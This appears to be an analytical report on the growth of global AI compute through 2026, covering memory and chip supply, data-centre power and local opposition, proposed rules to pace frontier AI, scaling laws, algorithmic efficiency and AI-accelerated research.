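TrendForce's forecasts imply that spending on processors, networks and buildings would fall by about 9% in 2027, even as the companies' total capex grew by 50%. The firm expects total capex to grow by 98% in 2026. For every $100 the companies spent in 2025, they would have $105 left after buying memory in 2026 and $95 in 2027.

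Memory seems unlikely to reach 68% of capex without a drastic change, since servers and networking together take only about 65% of Alphabet's infrastructure spending. TSMC is also planning for much higher processor sales. But even a smaller increase in memory's share would matter to anyone who uses capex to judge how fast compute is growing.

Most of the extra money becomes profit for memory makers. Wei put their gross margin at 86%, compared with about 75% at Nvidia. Memory makers charge Nvidia much less than they charge hyperscalers, according to Digital Today, so the shortage hurts Nvidia less than most buyers. AMD has no such advantage and is more exposed, so the shortage also shifts market share towards Nvidia, the largest chip designer.

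### What the suppliers are building

High profits encourage chipmakers to build factories, so a shortage should eventually correct itself. In July, TSMC raised its 2026 capital budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion. In October it raised its sales growth forecast to 44% but left the budget unchanged, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The budget is about 35% of expected revenue, compared with around 30% over the past three years, according to techsoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings*. TSMC will spend 70% to 80% of the budget on advanced processes and another 10% to 20% on packaging, testing and mask making combined.

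TSMC expects two new 3-nanometre factories to start volume production in 2027, one in southern Taiwan in the first half and one in Arizona in the third quarter. Two more should follow in 2028, in Taiwan and Japan. The company also expects to more than double its yearly 2-nanometre capacity in 2027, according to *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese-language account of its October earnings call. Analysts surveyed by Bloomberg forecast average capital spending of $75 billion for TSMC in 2027, while UBS forecasts $90 billion.

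These factories also depend on ASML, a Dutch company, for the machines that print the finest circuit patterns. Each machine takes 12 to 18 months to deliver. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion. In October it acknowledged that the supply of tools was tight, though it said it had planned for this with its suppliers.

Some customers now want to pay for factories. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chipmaking project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, provided it runs the plant. Large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the ASML machines for those lines.

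Memory makers began 2026 cautiously. TrendForce expected SK Hynix to invest $20.5 billion, up 17%, and Samsung's memory business to invest $20 billion, up 11%, according to I-Connect007's *Memory Industry to Maintain Cautious CapEx in 2026*. The combined $40.5 billion is about a fifth of global DRAM sales in the third quarter alone. TrendForce made the forecast before most of the price rise, so actual spending may well be higher.

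Extra spending could not have raised supply much in 2026 because DRAM makers were short of cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where they make chips. Only Samsung and SK Hynix had room for slightly more equipment. TrendForce expects the gap between supply and demand to widen in 2027, and forecasts that DRAM revenue will rise to $903 billion that year, from $619 billion in 2026.

A chip shortage weakens the cycle immediately, but the factories that would relieve it take years to build. If demand has slowed by the time they open, they will create a glut instead.

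### How fast the world's AI compute is growing

Despite these limits, Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, doubling roughly every seven months. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of that capacity. The estimates for individual products are fairly rough. For the third quarter of 2024, for example, Epoch AI's central figure is about 791,000 Nvidia H100s and H200s, with a 90% range from 676,000 to 930,000.

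Not all the chips that companies have bought are running. By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If each chip took three months to go into service, about 16 million of those were operating, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). With a six-month delay, the figure is about 12 million.

Growth of 3.3-fold a year will be difficult to maintain. Hyperscalers' capex has grown by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically offered about 30% more performance per dollar each year. Together, these trends increase purchases of compute about 2.2-fold a year. Purchases rose faster in 2025, about 2.7-fold, and the total stock tripled.

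If purchases grew only 2.2-fold in 2026, the stock would grow about 2.5-fold, and its annual growth would slow towards 2.2-fold over the following years. In May, Epoch AI expected roughly another tripling in 2026. Higher memory prices make the lower figure more plausible because they reduce the yearly improvement in performance per dollar.

### Why frontier labs cannot outgrow the total for long

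OpenAI has expanded even faster than the world total. Its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew faster than its power capacity, about fourfold a year, because newer chips do more work per watt. OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15% and 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

A lab can raise its share of the chip supply by renting a rival's data centre. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone gave it the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s without requiring any new chips. Competition for existing chips can also raise rental prices. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI considers Anthropic and OpenAI the most likely cause.

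Epoch AI calculates that if the two labs started with 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled theirs every year while the total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. If other frontier labs grew as quickly, the two labs' growth would have to slow sooner.

The limit could also take effect well before 80%. Labs will presumably first take the compute that its current users value least, because it is the cheapest to get. A lab would have to offer Google and Meta a very high price for the chips that run their advertising business.

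Once the labs use most of the world's compute, they could keep quadrupling theirs only if AI capex more than doubled each year. Capex will perhaps be $1 trillion in 2027, and Epoch AI thinks it could keep growing that fast from there only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically. Even if spending stayed flat, AI would still progress, because companies would add new and better chips every year and researchers would keep improving how they use them.

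### Does each tenfold increase take a year longer?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times, the delays between deciding to add capacity and having it in use, might slow the loop even if money is plentiful. On this argument, investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase in compute at once, because they do not know what it will earn. They will pay for perhaps a tenfold increase, see how well the resulting models sell, and then decide on the next. They have to wait longer for larger increases.

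| Investment in one lab's compute | What the lab has to wait for | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | about half a year |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
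| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

From these figures, Epoch AI estimates that lead times grow by about a year for each tenfold increase in scale. It put OpenAI's compute at over $15 billion in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace, a lab would have $1 trillion worth of compute around 2030, but delays that add up from one round of investment to the next would push the date to around 2035. The forecast covers all of a lab's compute, which may be spread over many sites. It does not directly limit the size of a single training run, since a lab can devote a larger share of its compute to training for a year or two.

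OpenAI's spending has so far shown no sign of the predicted slowdown, and has grown faster than even the forecast without delays. Press reports put its cloud computing bill at $16 billion in 2025. Growth of 2.2-fold would have brought that to about $35 billion in 2026, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion.

It is still too early to reject the forecast, because spending in 2026 largely reflects data centres that companies began earlier, and the longest delays apply to investments several times larger. Growth could still slow once a lab needs new chip factories of its own.

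The events of 2026 cast doubt on two of the argument's assumptions. One is that investors wait for results before paying for the next expansion. Alphabet has already committed to $924 billion of future purchases, and TSMC plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, although it gives no schedule. Because the rounds of investment overlap, a longer lead time delays the results without necessarily delaying the next order, but companies then commit far more money before they learn whether the last expansion paid off.

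A lab that needs billions of dollars' worth of compute can rent an existing data centre instead of waiting for someone to build one, as Anthropic did in its deal with xAI. This works only while other companies have compute to rent out.

Chip factories can also go up faster than the table suggests. In October 2026, TSMC announced that it would build another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, with production starting in the first half of 2028, less than two years later. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years includes permits and preparation, and draws mainly on American experience. TSMC can build faster in Tainan because it already knows the process and the place. TSMC says a new process still takes five to seven years to go from development to high-volume production.

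At the time, Epoch AI gave several reasons to doubt its forecast. Investors might learn to predict a model's economic value before its release, which would shorten the wait. Builders can sometimes beat the typical one to two years by a wide margin, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus data centre in 122 days. A determined government could spend heavily in advance, and companies can apply for permits before they have the money. Robots and AI might eventually speed up construction. Epoch AI thought the extra delay per tenfold increase might be only half as long as it had estimated. But it was confident that lead times would lengthen, and warned that it might have overlooked other constraints, such as training enough construction workers.

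### Losing a market or losing Taiwan

A political decision or a war could change chip supply far faster than any factory can. Export controls on finished components mainly change who gets them. In December 2024, Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to customers in China. New American controls then closed most of that market, which made more memory available to American companies without any increase in production. The four US chip designers were increasing their purchases at the time, and their share of the world's HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025.

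Controls on raw materials can reduce chip production. According to a Wccftech headline, Japan's output of a chipmaking gas fell to zero after China cut off tungsten, leaving TSMC, SK Hynix and Samsung exposed. Running out of a material can halt a factory if there is no substitute, even if the material accounts for very little of a chip's cost.

A conflict over Taiwan would do much greater damage, because TSMC makes over 90% of the advanced processors in AI servers and most of its factories are on the island. If the world's AI compute would otherwise have tripled in a year, a blockade that cut off nine tenths of the new chips would limit its growth to 20% before counting losses. If 30% of the stock dropped out of use each year, as *GATE* assumes, the total would shrink by 10%. Owners would probably keep old chips running longer, though, because replacements would be scarce.

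Spending on AI chips would fall sharply because companies could not buy them, even if customers wanted more AI than ever. Rents for compute would rise, whereas they would fall in a downturn caused by weak demand. Companies that already owned many chips could do well for a time. Chip designers such as Nvidia would have little to sell, and labs that rent their compute might face much higher bills when their contracts ended.

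Customers could not quickly move to Samsung or Intel, because switching manufacturers takes about five years, according to Wei. A designer has to adapt its chip to the new factory's process, test it and wait for the manufacturer to add capacity. TSMC's factories abroad would be the quickest replacement, but only five or six of the plants it plans for the next few years are outside Taiwan, compared with 13 on the island.

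## Electricity, building sites and government limits

A finished chip adds no computing capacity until someone installs it and turns it on. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 chips draws well over 100 kilowatts, about as much as a hundred American homes. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which a cooling system has to remove. The chips therefore sit idle until they have a suitable building, a grid connection and a utility with enough power to sell.

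### What six months of waiting costs

A chip waiting to be used barely wears out, but it still loses part of its useful life, the years in which it earns enough to be worth running. Newer chips do more work per dollar and per watt, and they reach the market on the same date whether or not the older ones are in use.

Suppose a company pays $1 million for chips that will be worth running until five years after delivery. If the chips start running at once, they earn $1.125 million after running costs, a surplus of $125,000 over the purchase price. The cost of starting six months late depends on how those earnings are spread over the five years.

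| Yearly earnings | Lost in a six-month delay | Result after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at $225,000 | $112,500 | Surplus of $12,500 |
| Falling from $375,000 in the first year to $75,000 in the fifth | $187,500 | Loss of $62,500 |

If earnings are steady, the delay costs a tenth of the revenue but nine tenths of the surplus. If rents fall as chips age, the first months are the most valuable, and each month of waiting costs almost 3% of lifetime earnings. The company also has to pay interest on the $1 million while it earns nothing.

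This cost tends not to appear in company accounts. Depreciation normally starts when equipment is ready for use, so chips in a warehouse do not reduce reported profit even though they are becoming obsolete.

The example overstates the loss if old chips keep their value, as they did in 2026. Wallstreetcn reported that renting a B200, one of Nvidia's recent chips, cost $6.01 an hour on the spot market in October, 40% more than the low in January. Even the much older A100 still rented well. If rents stay high, owners can run their chips longer and recover some of what they lost at the start.

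### Microsoft's late capacity

Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, less than the $50 billion-plus it had forecast (Sterling, *Bubble or Boom?*, 2026). It had planned to rent chips from other cloud companies, but some of those contracts slipped to the first half of 2027 (金融界, *部分GPU算力合同延期，微软下调2026年资本开支预期至1700亿美元*, 2026). Microsoft expects its spending to speed up as the capacity arrives, so the $5 billion cut in its 2026 guidance mostly delays spending.

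Business Insider used satellite images to trace the shortfall to slow construction by Microsoft's neocloud partners, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026). EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) reports that one partner, IREN, moved its target of more than $4 billion a year in AI cloud revenue into 2027 after earning $200 million in its latest quarter, a fifth of the pace it needs.

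Investors treated the delay as bad news for the neoclouds. Shares in CoreWeave, Nebius and IREN fell (Scott, 2026, *Microsoft's $5.5B Capex Miss Hammers Neocloud Shares*). But Microsoft's own customers were still buying more. Azure revenue rose 48% to $33.17 billion, beating analysts' forecasts (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*).

Microsoft had already made a larger cut to its capex forecast in July, from $190 billion to $175 billion, for a different reason. *微软下调全年资本支出预期，投资Anthropic获益32亿美元* (陆, 2026) reports that the company expected more of its data-centre leases to be operating leases instead of finance leases. A finance lease resembles buying on credit and counts as capex, while an operating lease is closer to ordinary rent and does not. Microsoft could therefore report $15 billion less capex while using just as many data centres. Neither cut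 is evidence of falling demand.

### Hardware waiting for power

In October 2026, Business Insider reported on internal documents from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Some of its American data centres had room for more racks but not enough electricity to run them, so Amazon was keeping new Nvidia hardware in warehouses.

Amazon used to pay for racks once they were in the data centre. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership and pays earlier because it fears other buyers will get the hardware first. It expected to receive about $5 billion of racks this way in August and about $3 billion a month after that, according to TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026).

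Those sums cover everything Amazon expected to receive early, which may be far more than the equipment it can't yet power. Nobody outside the company knows how many racks are in storage or how long they have been there. If Amazon had installed none of the racks due in August and September, about $8 billion worth would have been in storage, equal to 16% of AWS's capex for the quarter.

Amazon's spokesperson said it is normal to store finished hardware near its destination. The company also denies lacking an overall plan for installing the racks, according to *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* (SecurityDog, 2026). One supply team had complained in an email that it had no clear forecast for getting the racks into data centres. Some backlog is normal when purchases grow quickly, since even a three-month installation time would have left about a fifth of the world's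 AI chips idle at the end of 2025.

Microsoft has had the same problem. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in a November 2025 podcast interview that the company had chips in inventory that it could not plug in because it lacked power and finished buildings. TechSpot calls such idle hardware a growing phenomenon among cloud companies, though all its examples are from Amazon. The problem has therefore affected at least two of the largest buyers, but nobody can tell how common it is across the industry without figures for how many chips are waiting.

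The underlying shortage of powered sites is better documented and goes back at least to 2024. Fortune's *Amazon's datacenter buildout is pushing limits* (2024) describes an internal Amazon document listing problems with power, zoning, permits, water and labour across the Americas. The Information's *AI Infrastructure* reports that by December 2025, executives and investors expected construction delays to be one of the main themes of 2026. Morgan Stanley estimates that American data centres will be 32 gigawatts short of power through 2028, about a third of what they need.

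Amazon is moving some of its shopping website's computing to other regions, partly because power is scarce around Dublin, TechForge (2026) reported. In West Texas, it is paying to house construction workers because there are too few plumbers and electricians nearby. If a building is late, Amazon can also lose the electricity for it, because some grid agreements let the utility withdraw power that a customer does not use in time.

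In 2023, Prasad Kalyanaraman, the executive in charge of AWS's AI infrastructure, promised that the division's capacity shortage would end by 2027. He now expects demand to exceed capacity that year too.

These limits have slowed construction but have not stopped it. The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and the record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Amazon has 44 gigawatts in development, more than three times the 13.9 gigawatts it operates, according to the research firm Cleanview. Some of those projects may never open, because developers often plan more sites than they finish.

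A shortage of finished sites can raise or lower reported capex. Microsoft's capex fell below its forecast because its suppliers were late. Amazon's early purchases raise its capex now, even though the racks may not generate revenue for months. Capex is therefore a poor guide to how much compute is coming into use in any one quarter.

### What American voters restricted

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that opponents won 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota.

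Voters were angry about utility bills and pollution, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists land use and local control among their concerns. These votes don't measure national opinion, because such questions tend to reach the ballot where a project has already provoked opposition.

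The measures restrict very different things. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) lists the main kinds, and their likely effects can be inferred from how each one works.

| Kind of measure | What it restricts | Likely effect on construction |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or moratorium | New data centres in one place, for good or for a time | Moves projects elsewhere |
| Cap on megawatts | The size of a data centre | Moves large projects or splits them up |
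| Zoning vote | Building on a particular site | Delays or moves one project |
| Vote on a developer agreement | A deal between a town and a developer | Delays, changes or moves one project |
| Voter-approval rule | Future projects that lack voters' consent | Adds delay and risk |
| Advisory question | Nothing by itself | Puts pressure on officials |

A town's ban on a data centre reduces the country's total compute in the long run only if the developer cannot find another site with power. The United States has about 19,000 towns and cities, so 40 defeats rule out only a small share of them, though most of the rest have no large grid connection to spare. A developer who moves may also have to start again with a new utility, so a ban that only relocates a data centre can still reduce the country's compute for a year or two.

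Local restrictions will probably have their largest effect around 2028 and 2029, because companies secure land and power two to three years before they need them. If enough places adopt restrictions, the remaining sites will become more expensive, and many local bans could together limit total construction.

Companies can also pay to reduce opposition. A TechSpot headline puts Amazon's spending to win over towns fighting its data centres at $1 billion. That is less than 0.5% of its planned capex for 2026, so Amazon could probably afford to offer residents better terms if that helped.

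A state government can do more than a county to reduce total data center construction because a developer cannot escape its rules by moving to the next county. Texas could be the first big test. During the campaign, its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, called on the outgoing governor to impose a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock, 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). She has not yet shown whether she will impose one herself.

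James Talarico, who won a US Senate seat in Texas, wants to end the state's sales tax exemption for data centres, whose projected cost is approaching $3.3 billion. The decision rests with the state legislature, where he will have no vote. At the state rate of 6.25%, the tax would add $62,500 to the price of $1 million worth of chips. If the chips earn money at a steady rate, the owner would lose about as much from a delay of just over three months. The tax would make some projects unprofitable and send others to neighbouring states.

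### How rules to slow frontier AI could affect investment

Governments could also restrict how labs use their data centres. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require frontier labs to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Labs would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

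Such rules could reduce investment even before the government blocked anything, because investors pay for chips now in the hope of selling better models later. The labs' revenue has been growing about threefold a year. If all of that growth depends on a much stronger model each year, and a 90-day wait stretches the time between models from 12 months to 15, revenue would grow about 2.4-fold a year. After three years it would be 14 times its starting level instead of 27 times, and a lab that had ordered compute for threefold growth would have nearly twice what it needed.

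A government's power to block training is harder for investors to price than a fixed wait, because they cannot know when the government will use it or for how long. A lender financing a data centre for one lab's training runs would have to consider how much the building could earn if the lab could not train there. It might charge more interest or refuse the loan. Fitzgerald makes an exception for "serious 'pacing' of the AI market" in his $1 trillion forecast for 2027.

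Most demand would probably survive. The calculation above assumes that progress stops during each wait, but Amodei's proposal would delay only the new model's use in building its successor. The lab could sell the new model in the meantime and continue its research with the old one. Revenue can also grow without better models, as more companies adopt existing ones.

Chips that a lab cannot use for training can run models for customers instead. Amazon expects demand to exceed its capacity, so for now these chips should be easy to rent out. OpenAI and Anthropic together used less than a fifth of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and rules for frontier training would not directly affect most of the rest. Slower progress could make existing chips and models more profitable, because their replacements would arrive later.

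However, the labs account for a larger share of new orders than of existing compute, because their compute has been growing faster than the world total. If a few labs lowered their expectations, much of the growth in orders could disappear even while most existing demand remained. Capex would then grow more slowly, but it would not necessarily fall.

A single wait of 60 to 90 days would probably matter little to investors who already accept longer delays for electricity. Repeated or open-ended blocks on training would be more serious, particularly for neoclouds that have borrowed to build for one lab.

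The proposal may also never become law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that companies shape regulation to their own advantage. If Sacks is right, the rules could keep out new competitors and so make the largest labs more attractive to investors.

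## What more compute buys, and how slower spending would delay progress

Labs use their chips to train models, test research ideas and run finished models for customers. To keep models improving at the same pace, labs have to keep multiplying the compute they use or find ways to use it more efficiently. Much recent progress has come from efficiency gains, but finding them also takes compute. A fall in spending could therefore slow both the growth in compute and the gains in efficiency.

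### Scaling laws

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and training makes it more likely to repeat what worked.

Scaling laws describe how prediction improves as pretraining compute grows. The usual measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how it is calculated. Researchers give the model text it did not see in training and record the probability it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, and lower is better.

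The usual scaling law is a power law:

loss = floor + constant × compute^(−*a*)

The floor is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is not perfectly predictable. The exponent *a* is small. If it is 0.046, ten times as much compute removes only about a tenth of the loss above the floor.

| Training compute | Loss above the floor | Improvement on the previous row | Extra compute needed |
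|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | | |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 90 |
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.08 | 900 |

If the smallest of these training runs cost $10 million, the largest would cost $10 billion at the same chip prices. A lab that raised its budget by the same dollar amount each year would soon see very little improvement.

Small falls in loss can make a model much more useful. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score. Cunningham and colleagues use a slope that implies ten times as much training compute adds about 15 points. For comparison, OpenAI's best score rose by about 8.5 points between August 2025 and March 2026, according to Epoch AI.

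Labs can also raise capability without lowering pretraining loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on Epoch AI's scale, a 22-point gain would otherwise have taken about 30 times as much training compute.

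More compute also improves capability after training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) describes how models can do better on a task by using more compute on it, in some cases far more than they used on any one task during training. A customer with a smaller compute budget may therefore get worse results from the same model.

### Getting more from the same compute

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a lab needs to reach a given capability, so doubling efficiency halves the compute needed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Estimates of the yearly gain at the frontier range from about threefold for pretraining to tenfold for the whole training process.

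The word "algorithmic" is slightly misleading, because much of the gain comes from better training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of publicly known methods and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The largest run used 10^19 operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier model, and the tests were fairly easy, so the relative gains could differ for frontier models.

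Research on efficiency takes a lot of compute because most ideas have to be tested by training models. In 2024, final training runs used about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

Some discoveries also bring their full benefit only in large training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design saves 10% at a small scale but makes a much larger run four times as efficient. If compute stopped growing, labs would gain less from such discoveries. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues consider, capability would eventually stop rising, however good the algorithms became.

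That extreme seems unlikely. Labs have had little reason to look for methods that suit small runs while their compute has grown so quickly, and they would probably look harder if their compute stopped growing. Davidson also expects scale dependence to be only a small obstacle to progress driven by software alone.

### Has compute or efficiency contributed more?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that better training methods can produce more capable models with the same compute or less, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*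 (2026).

Other developers may have relied more on compute. The highest public estimate of training compute for any model is about 9.4 × 10^26 operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Our World in Data. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for 57% of the combined growth in compute and efficiency if efficiency grows threefold a year, and 39% if it grows tenfold. Kaplan's claim is plausible for the industry as well as for Anthropic, but it depends on which estimate of efficiency growth is right.

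The 10^26 figure covers the training of individual models and leaves out the experiments that made the training efficient, so it doesn't follow that labs could do without much of their spending. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements of pretraining loss. They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of their training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that progress in prediction underlies most other advances in AI.

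METR researchers fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, seven times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

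A scaling law alone would not produce this acceleration. If compute grew at a steady rate and nothing else changed, the loss would fall by less each year. Unless the measurements are misleading, OpenAI must have increased compute unusually fast or found better methods or data. Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against training compute, which would help separate these explanations, but OpenAI has not published one.

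The sevenfold figure is also high in large part because earlier progress was so slow. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text little better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. OpenAI made most of its progress in those years through later stages of training. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), LessWrong commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the delayed research all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms. If this is right, much of the acceleration came from catching up and will not last.

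The measurements are also uncertain. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Broader capability indices do not show the same break in 2026. METR researchers suggest this may be because models differ in how much they benefit from producing longer answers, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

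No one can tell how much improvement remains. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists the unknown floor on perplexity as one of four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. OpenAI's record is good evidence that pretraining can still improve, but investors can't use it to calculate what the next billion dollars of compute will buy.

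### Is AI speeding up its own development?

A strong enough software loop could keep labs progressing quickly even when their supply of chips stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether it can sustain an acceleration by multiplying three numbers:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency

The product of the three numbers has to exceed 1. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the calculation uses a return to research of 1. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third number, the effect of capability on research productivity, therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. One more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

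The estimate of the actual figure starts from a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. In early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point, well below the 15% threshold.

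Even 9% may be too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains. If the true gain was twofold, as the more optimistic answers in a METR survey of technical workers suggest, each point added about 4%. The average could also hide a recent increase in the gain per point. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, each of those added about 19%, which is above the threshold. The calibration is reasonable evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but weaker evidence about late 2026.

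METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Tadepalli's *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Outsiders cannot check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

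Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%. In the formula he uses, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Doubling labour alone, whether human or AI, speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. A lab whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, so part of the acceleration comes from the extra compute. On this view, a lab that could not afford more chips would lose much of the benefit of its AI researchers.

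Reinforcement learning could also explain the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's capability scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

### How compute growth sets the pace

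METR measures AI progress by the length of software tasks a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take humans. This "time horizon" doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) derive how slower compute growth would affect it.

They assume that task length depends on effective compute, the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. Its growth rate is then

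growth of task length = *γ* × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

where *γ* is the percentage by which task length rises when effective compute rises by 1%. These are logarithmic growth rates, so compute that doubles every year is growing half as fast as compute that quadruples.

Algorithmic efficiency improves through experiments, but may become harder to improve as it rises:

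growth of algorithmic efficiency = constant × experiment compute^*λ* / algorithmic efficiency^*β*

If experiment compute grows steadily, efficiency settles at a steady growth rate as well. The top and bottom of the fraction must then grow equally fast, so *λ* times the growth of experiment compute equals *β* times the growth of efficiency. That gives

growth of algorithmic efficiency = (*λ* / *β*) × growth of experiment compute

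If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, the two results combine into

growth of task length = *γ* × (1 + *λ* / *β*) × growth of research compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of task length, as long as *γ* stays constant. Whitfill and colleagues infer that *γ* is constant because task length and compute both grew steadily up to 2025. They estimate *γ* at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for *λ* / *β* at OpenAI. With those values, almost half of the effect of slower compute growth comes from slower research on algorithms.

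To test whether *γ* is constant, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family share nearly the same algorithms, so they differ mainly in compute. If *γ* is constant, task length should rise in a straight line with compute on logarithmic scales, at the same slope in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the groups of results, and 95% after an adjustment for models that had not used their compute most efficiently.

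With a slope of 0.45, ten times as much compute lets a model complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. But the line flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers estimated many of the task lengths from other benchmarks. They do not consider the test decisive. It also leaves out how experiments produce better algorithms, the more disputed part of the theory.

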